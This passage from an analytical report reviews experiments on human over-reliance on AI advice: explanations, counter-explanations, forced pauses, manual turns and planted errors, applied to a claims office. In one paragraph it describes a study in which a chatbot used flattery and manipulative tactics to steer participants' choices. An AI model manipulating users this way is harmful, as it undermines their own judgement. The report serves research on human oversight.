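All the evidence for these cues comes from short sessions. The first drone experiment lasted at most 8.5 minutes, and participants in the second took about nine minutes on average. Srinivasan and Thomason gave each person 30 problems and triggered interventions based on that person's own trust ratings. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that tested behaviour-triggered cues over a working shift, though one may exist.

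*CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026), the most recent closed-loop study, is also small. Fifteen people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks, with about ten recorded steps per session. The software estimated their trust mainly from whether they accepted each answer, and partly from their ratings. Unknown to participants, a researcher scored the chatbot's trustworthiness and sometimes inserted flaws. If estimated trust exceeded the chatbot's score by more than a set margin, the software displayed a warning: "Please verify the output carefully. The system can make mistakes."

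When this warning appeared on its own, estimated trust stayed the same on 21 of 26 occasions. That result looks much less promising than the one for the written message in the drone experiment, but Ding and colleagues did not design their study to test whether the warning caused any change. Their warning was also vaguer, and the software's trust estimates may not have reflected its benefits. A participant who followed the warning, checked the answer and accepted it because it was sound might show no fall in estimated trust.

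## Extra arguments for and against the advice

An argument about the particular case could show an operator what to look for, which a general message such as "Please verify the output carefully" does not. For example, the claims software might add a few sentences to each proposal giving reasons why the payment is right (a supporting explanation) or why it may be wrong (a counter-explanation). However, the operator may read either kind and still not open the claim file.

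### Supporting explanations can persuade without informing

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested adding plain-language explanations to an AI's advice. People accepted correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could be chance. The paper counts this as an improvement in appropriate reliance, because people accepted more correct advice and did not clearly accept more wrong advice. But the effect on acceptance did not differ significantly between correct and wrong advice (p = 0.39), and the paper warns against concluding that the explanations helped people tell the two apart.

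Other researchers have found the same pattern. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites work by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often, whether or not it was right. It also cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which a language model's explanations increased reliance on both its correct and its incorrect answers.

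*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where an AI wrongly disagreed with a person's first choice. With written explanations, people who had not used AI before switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people who had. Experienced users switched more often with bar charts (59.0%) than with written explanations, so experience did not protect them from every kind of explanation.

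Changing the explanation may not help much either. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people assessed claims with help from an AI and one of three kinds of explanation, one of which described the AI's uncertainty. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to over-reliance (p = 0.31). People also reported using the explanations less often when the AI was wrong (48.1%) than when it was right (55.5%).

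### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argues that an explanation is useful only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes this easy. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) had already put forward a similar idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They propose that people choose between relying on the advice, which takes almost no effort, and engaging with the task by doing it themselves or checking the advice. People make this choice, often unconsciously, by weighing the effort of engaging against the value of a correct answer.

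An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. In one of these experiments, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage.

In the earlier claims example, an operator whose checks took one minute had no reason to continue after 100 correct proposals in a row. If an explanation gave the page and line to compare, so that a check took 15 seconds, the same operator would keep checking until they had seen 700 correct proposals in a row. More than a third of operators would see 100 in a row by luck, but fewer than one in a thousand would see 700. If the explanation instead took 30 seconds to read and still left a minute's work in the file, an operator who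 treated reading it as part of the check would stop after about 33 correct proposals.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's route as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the route would find the mistake.

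In the first experiment, with 340 participants, over-reliance among people who saw no explanation was higher on medium mazes (25 squares by 25) than on easy ones (10 by 10). Highlighting the route on the maze made no clear difference at either size, but it reduced over-reliance on hard mazes (50 by 50), which take a lot of work to solve alone. In the second experiment, another 170 people saw the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. They over-relied more than people with highlighted routes, and about as much as people with no explanation.

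In an exploratory test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, which made the mistakes even easier to see. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit on a hard maze. In a fourth experiment, 114 people over-relied less when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In a fifth, 76 people chose between different kinds of help at different rates of pay, and gave up more money for a highlighted route than for a written one.

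These results support the account, with some reservations. Highlighting did not help on medium mazes, although the account predicted that it would. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that those mazes were not hard enough, but the account doesn't specify in advance how hard a task must be. They also did not randomly assign people to the two kinds of explanation, because they recruited the people with written directions after the first experiment and compared them with its participants. Finally, a fluent paragraph supporting a wrong payment may contain no evidence of the mistake as clear as a route through a wall.

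Later evidence on rewards broadly fits the account. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people asked an AI for advice less often when they had money at stake. Money also improved their accuracy, but only when advice was available. Even so, access to the advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to say they didn't know the answer.

### Written reasons in a tutoring task

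*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations on a more realistic task. Forty-seven trained tutors and 48 people recruited online judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Everyone judged 20 examples on each of five screens. One screen had no AI advice, and the other four showed a verdict from GPT-4, a language model, alone or with written reasoning, highlighted phrases, or both. The AI was right on 16 of the 20 examples on each screen, including the first five.

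The table combines the two groups. There were only two possible verdicts, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong had given the same answer as the AI.

| Screen | Mistakes when AI was wrong | Mistakes when AI was right | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 53% | 24% | 71% |
| Verdict only | 71% | 17% | 72% |
| Verdict and written reasoning | 77% | 14% | 74% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 72% | 15% | 73% |
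| Verdict and both | 78% | 12% | 75% |

Written reasoning increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance (p = 0.004 for each), while highlighting had no significant effect on either. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy. People spent about six or seven seconds on each example with the verdict alone, and ten to thirteen with either kind of explanation.

The first row shows that over-reliance figures can be misleading. People got 53% of these examples wrong without advice, so the AI's verdict accounts for only about 18 of the 71 percentage points in the second row. Written reasoning added another six or seven points.

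Written reasoning seems to have made people more reluctant to object without making them better at spotting mistakes. If we apply the signal detection formulas to the averages, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.4 with or without written reasoning, but the criterion for objecting rises from about 0.75 to 0.93.

The cost-benefit account explains only part of this result. People took about seven seconds to judge an example without help, so an explanation that added several seconds of reading was unlikely to make checking less work than doing the task. But the account does not explain why over-reliance rose, because the written directions in the maze experiment were also laborious to check and left over-reliance unchanged. Persuasion probably has an effect of its own, since a paragraph about why some praise is effective may be persuasive in a way that a list of turns hardly is.

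An employer might still accept this effect if missed errors did little harm. If written reasons changed behaviour by the same number of percentage points in the claims office, they would prevent about 14 needless objections per shift and let through one extra error every four shifts. That would be a good exchange unless a missed error did more than about 50 times as much harm as a needless objection.

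Chen and colleagues also conclude that novices over-relied on the AI while experts under-relied on it. When shown only the AI's verdict, tutors accepted 66% of its wrong verdicts and rejected 21% of its right ones, while people recruited online accepted 76% and rejected 13%. Without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the online recruits (70% compared with 71%), so their greater willingness to overrule it may have come from confidence in their training rather than greater skill.

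### An AI that argues the opposing case

If supporting reasons make people too ready to agree, opposing reasons might correct this. Some organisations appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view regardless of their own. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people given this role struggled to argue points they did not believe, so their objections were weak. A language model can generate objections to any view on request, without the awkwardness of one colleague constantly opposing another. The same paper describes an experiment in which Chiang and colleagues had a language model play devil's advocate in groups doing a risk-prediction task. The model could improve the groups' decisions, but only under certain conditions.

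*Cognitive Agency Surrender* (Xu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) makes a mainly theoretical case for designers to use such disagreement routinely. It argues that a single fluent conclusion encourages people to stop thinking, while conflicting arguments give them something to resolve. It also warns against debates between models that are too similar, because they may share the same mistakes.

Palod and colleagues tested showing people arguments both for and against an AI's answer. The participants had finished high school, and the problems came from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, so most could follow the arguments but not solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

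| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Arguments for | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66% | 51% |

People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues say that only this group accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw no explanation, but in their own figures people who saw the summary did too, though the improvement was smaller.

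The differences could also be due to chance. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, and the paper's main text reports no significance tests. Even if we treat every judgement as independent, a gap as large as the one between 58% and 47% would occur by chance about one time in nine.

If the estimates are taken at face value, arguments for the answer also gave people some useful information. Sensitivity (d′) was about 0.2 with no explanation, 0.4 with arguments for the answer, and 0.5 with arguments on both sides. The main difference was that one-sided arguments made people more reluctant to reject an answer, while two-sided arguments left their criterion roughly unchanged.

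People's opinions of an explanation were a poor guide to its value. They rated the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time and the two-sided ones 72%. When they found the model's full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of its answers, and 44% of the accepted answers were wrong. An employer who asked operators which explanations they liked, and chose on that basis, might choose the most persuasive kind.

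### Counter-explanations when trust is high

Opposing arguments might be most useful when an operator is about to accept advice too readily. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this by measuring trust over a sequence of 30 decisions. For each decision, participants chose an answer alone, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

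Laypeople with university degrees answered two-option school science questions, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for fictional patients. Without AI, the laypeople were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its errors. One version was right 71% of the time, and its stated confidence was accurate. Another, used only for science questions, was right 64% of the time, and its stated confidence was too high. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

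Trust ratings were closely related to what people did on the next problem. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. These figures cover only cases where the doctor had first chosen a different diagnosis from the AI's, so they leave out mistakes that the doctor and the AI shared.

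This does not prove that trust caused the mistakes. The figures for high and low trust came from different people, and a doctor who found the cases difficult might both trust the AI more and be less able to recognise its errors. Changing what people saw when their trust was high was a better test of whether intervening at those moments can help.

In the main experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason showed some people a counter-explanation, written in advance by the language model GPT-4o, whenever their last trust rating was 9 or 10. One stated that a child had acute laryngitis, which was correct, but added that pain in the right tonsil might suggest tonsillitis or pharyngitis instead. The researchers had counter-explanations for both right and wrong answers, so people had to judge the objection itself and couldn't take its appearance as a sign that the AI had made a mistake.

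A separate experiment provided supporting explanations when trust was 4 or lower. The table gives the range of improvements across the three settings, measured only at the moments when each remedy applied. Total inappropriate reliance is over-reliance plus under-reliance.

| Remedy | Type of error it was meant to reduce | Reduction in that error | Reduction in total inappropriate reliance | Improvement in accuracy |
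|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-explanation at high trust | Over-reliance | 10–23% | 19–36% | 8–20% |
| Supporting explanation at low trust | Under-reliance | 13–31% | 9–38% | 10–19% |

The paper does not make clear whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. Either way, in at least one setting, total inappropriate reliance fell by more with counter-explanations than a drop in over-reliance alone could explain, so people must also have rejected less of the AI's correct advice. A weak objection to a correct answer may have reassured them, but the experiment did not test why.

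People benefited less from counter-explanations when they saw one on every problem rather than only when their trust was high. With the overconfident AI, people who always saw counter-explanations did worse at moments of high trust than people who saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may examine counter-explanations less closely when they always appear. Constant supporting explanations also made doctors less accurate. In both settings tested, people were most accurate when they saw each kind of explanation only at the relevant level of trust.

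The comparison at high trust has a weakness, because the counter-explanations could also affect who remained in it. If they lowered some people's trust below 9, those people contributed fewer later decisions, and the remaining decisions might have come from a different mix of people than in the group without counter-explanations. Counting every case where the person and the AI initially disagreed avoids this problem. The improvements were smaller by that measure but appeared in almost every setting. The samples were also small. When the researchers calculated results person by person, most high-trust comparisons had fewer than ten people with enough data.

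### Whether the argument or the delay helped

Reading an argument takes time, and the extra time might help regardless of the argument's content. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this on science questions with the well-calibrated AI. When trust was high, people had to wait ten seconds after seeing its advice before they could answer. The wait reduced total inappropriate reliance and improved accuracy, although it gave people no new information.

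A different delay, which showed the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice, did not improve people's decisions when trust was low. A pause seems more likely to help if it comes when the person has something to think about.

The supporting explanations came with a 15-second wait. If the counter-explanations did too, some of their apparent benefit may have come from the delay. A fairer test would add two groups that wait equally long, one with no text and one with irrelevant text, to show whether the counter-explanations themselves are worth producing.

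### Counter-explanations from a real language model

Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the science experiment with a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in place of the simulated AI. They ran the model ten times on each question and used its most common answer as the advice. When trust was high, they showed the reasoning from a run that had reached the other answer, and when it was low, they showed reasoning that supported the advice.

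Thirty people used this system and another 30 used the model without explanations. Over-reliance at high trust was 42.4% with explanations and 56.4% without, and under-reliance at low trust was 44.4% with them and 65.1% without. Across these high-trust and low-trust moments, people were right 67.8% of the time with explanations and 58.4% without.

This was closer to a real devil's advocate, since the model's reasoning supported a different answer. But the system could show an opposing argument only if at least one of the ten runs had produced one, so if the model made the same mistake in all ten, the operator would see no objection.

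### Finding out when trust is high

The timing in these experiments depended on people rating their trust after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from interaction records alone. The simplest used the AI's accuracy on the last five problems. Others compared its accuracy with the person's, or kept a running score that gave more weight to recent results. The most elaborate was a statistical model trained on 45 people's sessions.

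The best correlation between estimated and reported trust was 0.51 on sessions from 30 other people. None of the methods was good at finding moments of high trust, and the highest F1 score was 0.50. An F1 score combines the share of these moments that a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, so a method that found half of the moments and was wrong in half of its alarms would score 0.50.

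Asking people to rate their trust may be more practical. Over-reliance was 34.8% among people who rated their trust after each problem and 37.2% among people who did not, so giving the ratings seems to have had little effect. A claims operator who gave one rating every 20 claims would give 20 ratings in a shift, which would take little more than a minute in total.

Software could also use the AI's confidence, rather than an estimate of the user's trust, to decide when to show opposing arguments. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a system that explains alternative answers when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. This system would miss high-confidence errors, and they note that calculating a language model's uncertainty reliably is still difficult.

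### Would this work in the claims office?

Participants in Srinivasan and Thomason's main experiments saw about nine to eleven errors in 30 problems, while a claims operator would need more than two shifts to see nine. Participants also learned the correct answer every time, so a mistake by the AI could immediately lower their trust. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that most real settings don't give this feedback.

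This difference could make counter-explanations less effective. With one error in a hundred proposals and no feedback on unopened files, an operator's trust would probably rise to 9 or 10 and stay there. A system that showed counter-explanations only at high trust would then show them on nearly every claim. In the experiments, constant counter-explanations were less useful than those shown only at high trust, and in one setting they were harmful.

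Participants also had to choose an answer before seeing the advice, which gave them a view of their own to compare with the AI's. An operator who sees the software's proposal first has no such view, and might read an objection, find it unconvincing, and accept the proposal without opening the file. Two-sided arguments may still help in that situation, because most participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment saw the AI's answer before giving their own. But half of the answers in that experiment were wrong, and the improvement may have been due to chance.

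Reading the arguments would take time too. GPT-4o's counter-explanations could be up to 100 words long, which takes about 25 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Reading one of that length for each of 400 claims would take two hours and 47 minutes, and 396 of them would be objections to sound proposals. If the software showed them only for the 20 unusual claims in the earlier example, reading them would take about eight minutes. Three of those 20 proposals would be wrong, so the operator would also see errors often enough to find some of the objections correct.

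The objection should be quick to verify. An operator can check "The invoice is dated two days before the policy began" by comparing two dates, but checking "the damage may have had another cause" could require a new investigation. There is some support for giving people something specific to examine. Palod and colleagues report that Kim and colleagues found people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when sources were provided or when the explanations contained inconsistencies.

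## Pauses, breaks and turns of manual work

An employer can also change when and how an operator works without adding any information about the case. The operator might have to wait before accepting a proposal, take a break, or settle some claims by hand. Most of these changes affect the operator's attention. They affect trust only if they also expose the operator to the software's errors.

### Making people think before they accept

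A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick, habitual decision so that the person has to think about the case. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs, or have to rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions for AI advice:

- People made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
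- People waited 30 seconds for the suggestion while a message said that the AI was processing the image.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

In the experiment, 199 participants recruited online looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from about ten options. A simulated AI suggested a swap and explained it with figures for flavour and carbohydrates. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing the wrong ingredient. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

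The table shows how people did on the first choice, which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing cut over-reliance by 16 percentage points (p = 0.003), but people who got the AI's misleading advice still did far worse on these meals than those who had no AI. On the complete swap, people followed wrong advice 26% of the time with forcing and 30% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

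Accuracy across all meals barely changed, so people must have lost about as much on the AI's correct suggestions as they gained on its wrong ones. From the averages, we can estimate that people with immediate advice were right on about 72% of the meals where the AI was right, compared with 67% for people with forcing. If we count choosing a different ingredient as rejecting the advice, sensitivity (d′) rises from about 0.2 to 0.5 with forcing, and the criterion for objecting falls from about 0.5 to 0.2. Forcing seems to have made people somewhat better at telling wrong advice from right, and also more willing to reject both.

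The same changes in the claims office would catch about 0.6 more errors per shift and add about 20 needless objections. That would be worthwhile only if a missed error did more than about 30 times as much harm as a needless objection.

The effect seems to be more on attention than on trust. People with forcing rated their trust in the AI at 3.7 out of 5 on average and people with immediate advice rated theirs at 3.9, but the difference was not significant. In principle, the three versions should work differently. A wait only gives the operator time. A button does little for an operator who trusts the software, since they can click it at once and accept whatever appears. Deciding first gives the operator an answer to compare with the advice, and each disagreement is a reason to look again. If looking again settles who was right, the operator also learns something about how reliable the software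 is. Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three versions, but each person saw only three wrong suggestions per version, so the experiment was not well suited to detecting any.

### Did people dislike what worked best?

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Other researchers often cite this as a warning that effective safeguards will be unpopular. The conclusion rests mainly on correlations showing that people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong.

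A simpler explanation for that correlation is that someone who trusts the AI will both rate it highly and follow its mistakes, whether or not a forced step annoys them. The direct comparison is weaker evidence of dislike. People found the systems with forcing more complex, but their willingness to use them often averaged 3.6 out of 5, which was not significantly different from the 3.8 for immediate advice. The ratings of the three versions did not differ significantly either, so the experiment does not show which one people liked least.

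Forcing may also help some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues separated participants by "need for cognition", a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. On the complete swap, only high scorers improved significantly when the AI was wrong. But on the first choice, both groups improved by similar amounts (from 8% to 29% correct among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers), so employers may still find forcing useful for people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

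### Later experiments

Results since then have been mixed. Srinivasan and Thomason improved decisions by imposing a ten-second wait when trust was high, but more demanding forms of forcing have done less well.

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two experiments in which people saw only part of the AI's explanation, in the hope that they would work out the rest. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions compared with the baseline, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues. If a full explanation makes an error easy to see, hiding part of it makes checking harder, so people check less.

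*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested whether having to write something makes a warning more effective. In the study, 150 people, in five groups of 30, planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that used flattery and other manipulative tactics to steer their choices. People who had no help went along with the chatbot 71.7% of the time. A warning during the conversation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, their compliance was not detectably different from that of the group with no help.

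One possible reason is that composing a reply took attention away from the chatbot's message, but the experiment did not measure attention. Another is that people who had to explain themselves became persuaded by their own explanations. In one part of the task, where the chatbot favoured a particular brand, compliance was highest among the people who had to write, but nobody tested that difference statistically. With groups of 30, the experiment could reliably detect only medium-sized or larger effects, so the writing may have been harmless or even slightly useful. The task also involved resisting manipulation, which differs from spotting an honest mistake in a payment.

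*AI Watchdog* also cites a 2026 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues in which cognitive forcing failed to counter a biased AI in decisions about mental health emergencies. Together, these results make it hard to defend the assumption that more effort before a decision reduces over-reliance. The forced step has to direct effort towards evidence that could expose the AI's error.

### Stating reasons before approving

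Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI agents wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Among many remedies, they propose "reasoning probes", questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" that appear at high-stakes moments. The user has to think about the reasons for approving before the agent goes ahead.

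Their position paper contains no experiment of its own. The closest test is *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ahana Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026; a different Ghosh from the position paper's). In it, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as tidying up meeting minutes or summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a deliberate flaw (a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps), which carried through into the draft.

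After first looking at the plan, one group had to choose a step and identify what the AI had assumed in proposing it. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both tasks, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then gave written feedback, and the researchers checked whether it mentioned the flaw.

People who identified assumptions over-relied least and people who answered the what-if question over-relied most, a significant difference (p = 0.008). But neither group differed significantly from people who just clicked "Proceed", which is the relevant comparison for deciding whether to add a question at all. The questions did not significantly change the mental effort people reported. Users thought the what-if question was more helpful, so their opinions were again a poor guide to what worked.

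A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, looks worse for the assumptions question, with the odds of accurate feedback 55% lower than with no question (p = 0.002). But this analysis ranks the four groups in exactly the reverse of their order in the raw data, and it shows people doing better on the flawed plans, where the raw data show them doing worse. The simplest explanation, which only the researchers can confirm, is that the outcome was coded backwards. The adjusted result would then favour the assumptions question.

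There are other reasons for caution. The researchers assigned people to the groups in turn, so the groups should have started out about equal in size, but 60 people finished in the group without a question and only 45 in the assumptions group. If the less patient people in the assumptions group gave up, those who remained would look more careful. The assumptions question also came with multiple-choice answers written by GPT-4o, which may have helped by pointing out an assumption that people would not have thought of.

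The evidence for asking overseers to give reasons before they approve is therefore thin, and none of it comes from people who have been approving things for hours. Mitchell and colleagues observe that breaks and rotations keep working even when an overseer's judgement has declined, because they don't depend on it. But a reasoning probe relies on that judgement, and a claims operator on their 300th proposal can type "looks fine" as automatically as they can click "accept".

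A narrower question might be harder to answer by reflex. An operator who is asked "Why is this payment right?" can easily repeat the software's reasons. Answering "What date is on the repair invoice?" would require looking at the evidence, because the date is only in the file. This would help only with errors that the invoice could reveal.

### Taking the task back for a while

A larger interruption is to have the operator do the automated task by hand for a time. In a 1996 flight simulation experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, people monitoring automation caught more of its failures after a short period of manual control than before. The experiment was short and took place in a laboratory, so it does not show how often operators would need to repeat the manual work over weeks on the job.

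The result may not carry over to offices. In a flight simulator, a person who takes over the monitoring sees malfunctions, and so is reminded that they happen and what they look like. A claims operator who settles 20 ordinary claims by hand practises settling claims, but learns nothing about the software's errors unless they see what it would have proposed. Manual work of this kind might restore attention, but it would leave overtrust unchanged.

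Manual work can affect operators' trust in the software only if they compare their answers with the software's. This means deciding before seeing the advice, but on only a few claims. The choice of claims strongly affects the chance of including a software error. That chance is only 18% for 20 claims picked at random, but 96% for 20 of the unusual kind described earlier, on which the software is wrong 15% of the time.

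Seeing several errors in 20 claims might lower an operator's trust too much. An operator who didn't realise that these claims were exceptional could start objecting to sound proposals all day. Explaining why these claims were chosen should reduce that risk.

A random selection is less instructive on any one day, but it builds a useful record over time. If staff settle 20 random claims by hand each shift, after 50 shifts the office will have a record of 1,000 comparisons containing about ten errors. A record like this kept nearly all operators checking in the earlier example. Mitchell and colleagues also note that recording a person's own view first leaves an audit trail.

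Turns of manual work use up time the software was supposed to save. If settling a claim by hand took three minutes instead of the usual 72 seconds, twenty claims would take an hour of the shift instead of 24 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues would count part of that hour as training, since they recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI so that they remain able to judge its output. A count of errors caught this week would not include that benefit.

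An employer could also start a manual turn only when the operator's alertness seems to have dropped. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, recorded the brain activity of professional air traffic controllers during two simulated 45-minute scenarios based on real traffic at Munich airport. The automation did nearly everything in one scenario and varied in the other, where the controllers did most tasks by hand at the lowest level. Scalp electrode measurements distinguished changes in vigilance with up to 84% accuracy, and accuracy was only slightly lower with two electrodes than with the full set.

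This is far better than the result Ficarella and colleagues got from eye measurements, but they were predicting something different, the speed of the next response. Recognising a less vigilant state can help time a break or a manual turn, but it does not show whether the operator is about to miss an error. The method also requires electrodes, which few claims offices could persuade their staff to wear.

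### Rest breaks and other work

A rest break affects only the operator's attention, since it gives them no reason to think the software is less reliable. In Mackworth's wartime experiments, a half-hour break reduced or eliminated the decline in detection. Direct evidence on how breaks affect people who review AI output is hard to find.

In the older laboratory research, attention usually finished declining within 20 to 35 minutes. If the decline begins again after each break, a single break in the middle of an eight-hour shift would add perhaps another half-hour of good attention. Preventing the decline would take a break every 15 to 30 minutes, and few employers would pay for that. Attention may decline less quickly in claims work, for the reasons given earlier, but then breaks would also restore less.

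Changing tasks loses less working time than taking a break, because the operator keeps doing something useful. Mitchell and colleagues recommend moving people between tasks and sharing long or high-stakes supervision among several people so that each can rest. Underload theories give some reason to expect task changes to work, since variety makes the job less dull. But if people's mental resources do run down, another demanding task would be a poor substitute for rest. Researchers have not settled whether a very brief switch is enough, and some attempts to replicate promising results have failed. An office that wants to replace breaks with task switches should try them on its own staff first.

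Researchers have also tried to raise alertness in ways that have little to do with the schedule. Sebastiani and colleagues' list includes caffeine, chewing gum, video games, meditation, scents and weak electrical stimulation of the brain. Operators would not learn from these methods how often the software is wrong, either.

The benefit of these measures is limited, because rest helps people catch only the errors they miss when their attention fades. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving a break to anyone who misses a planted error, but someone who missed it because they had stopped opening files will still not open them after a break.

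### What a pause costs

A ten-second pause on each of 400 proposals takes up about 67 minutes of an eight-hour shift, while pausing on one proposal in ten takes less than seven minutes.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) supports this kind of selectivity for AI agents. Since people cannot approve every step in a long chain of actions, it recommends requiring human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. It would also let an agent that has proved reliable proceed with fewer approvals. Claims operators similarly check less after a good run, but they may be relying on a hundred claims that went well by luck, whereas the guidance calls for measured performance.

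Pausing on one proposal in ten takes less time mainly because it covers fewer proposals. If software picks them at random, the pauses will cover on average only 0.4 of the four errors. The next table assumes, as before, that each missed error loses 200 minutes. Its last column shows how much the pause must raise the operator's chance of catching an error, on the proposals it covers, to save as much time as the waiting takes. This calculation ignores any extra needless objections.

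| Where the pause appears | Waiting time per shift | Errors covered (of 4) | Improvement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 67 minutes | 4 | 8 percentage points |
| One claim in ten, at random | 7 minutes | 0.4 | 8 percentage points |
| The 20 unusual claims | 3 minutes | 3 | 0.6 percentage points |

Random pauses save time, but they cover proportionally fewer errors. Pausing only on unusual claims is worthwhile even if the pauses do little to improve error detection. But this requires knowing where the software tends to fail, and the fourth error, which is among the ordinary claims, would get no pause.

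An eight-point improvement seems a reasonable hope, since Buçinca and colleagues found a 16-point fall in over-reliance on the first choice. But their waits lasted 30 seconds, which would add up to 200 minutes across all 400 claims. A 16-point improvement would then catch 0.64 more errors per shift and save about 128 minutes. Spending the same 200 minutes on one-minute checks of 200 randomly chosen claims would find an average of two errors.

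So an employer with time to spare should usually use it for checks. These are hard to enforce, because software can make an operator wait or block a payment until someone has opened the file, but it cannot easily make them read it.

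## Planted errors

An employer can check whether operators read the files by planting errors, which are wrong proposals prepared in advance, among the software's proposals. The employer then knows straight away whether the operator caught each one. If the claims office adds 16 planted errors to the usual 400 proposals, the operator meets about 20 errors per shift instead of four. The software can also reveal each planted error after the operator's decision, which gives feedback that live work seldom provides.

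Planting errors also makes checking easier to measure. The employer would have 100 known results for each operator in just over six shifts, instead of 25 shifts with only the software's own errors.

Planted errors might help with both fading attention and growing trust. They give a bored operator something to find, and they break up the runs of correct proposals that lead operators to stop checking. With planting, fewer than 1% of operators would see no error in their first hundred proposals, compared with about 37% without it.

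### Threat image projection

Airport security has the longest experience with planted errors. Screeners search X-ray images of bags for guns and bombs, which they almost never encounter. Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which adds fake threats to these images. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain how it works:

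1. The system selects an X-ray image of a threat from a stored library.
2. It chooses a position and angle, then merges the threat with the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, matching the colour and sharpness.
3. The screener examines the combined image and decides whether the bag contains a threat.
4. A screener who reports the threat learns immediately that it was a projection.
5. The system records the response, and the airport calculates each screener's hit rate, the share of projected threats they caught.

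At many airports in the European Union, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must take more training and pass a test before they resume work.

Screeners typically catch 80 to 90% of projected threats, but they may catch a smaller share of real ones because some projections look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 professional screeners to rate 600 projected images from their own airport. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, or lay at an odd angle in a neatly packed bag. Others were in implausible places, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Such problems affected 65% of the images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat in a bag.

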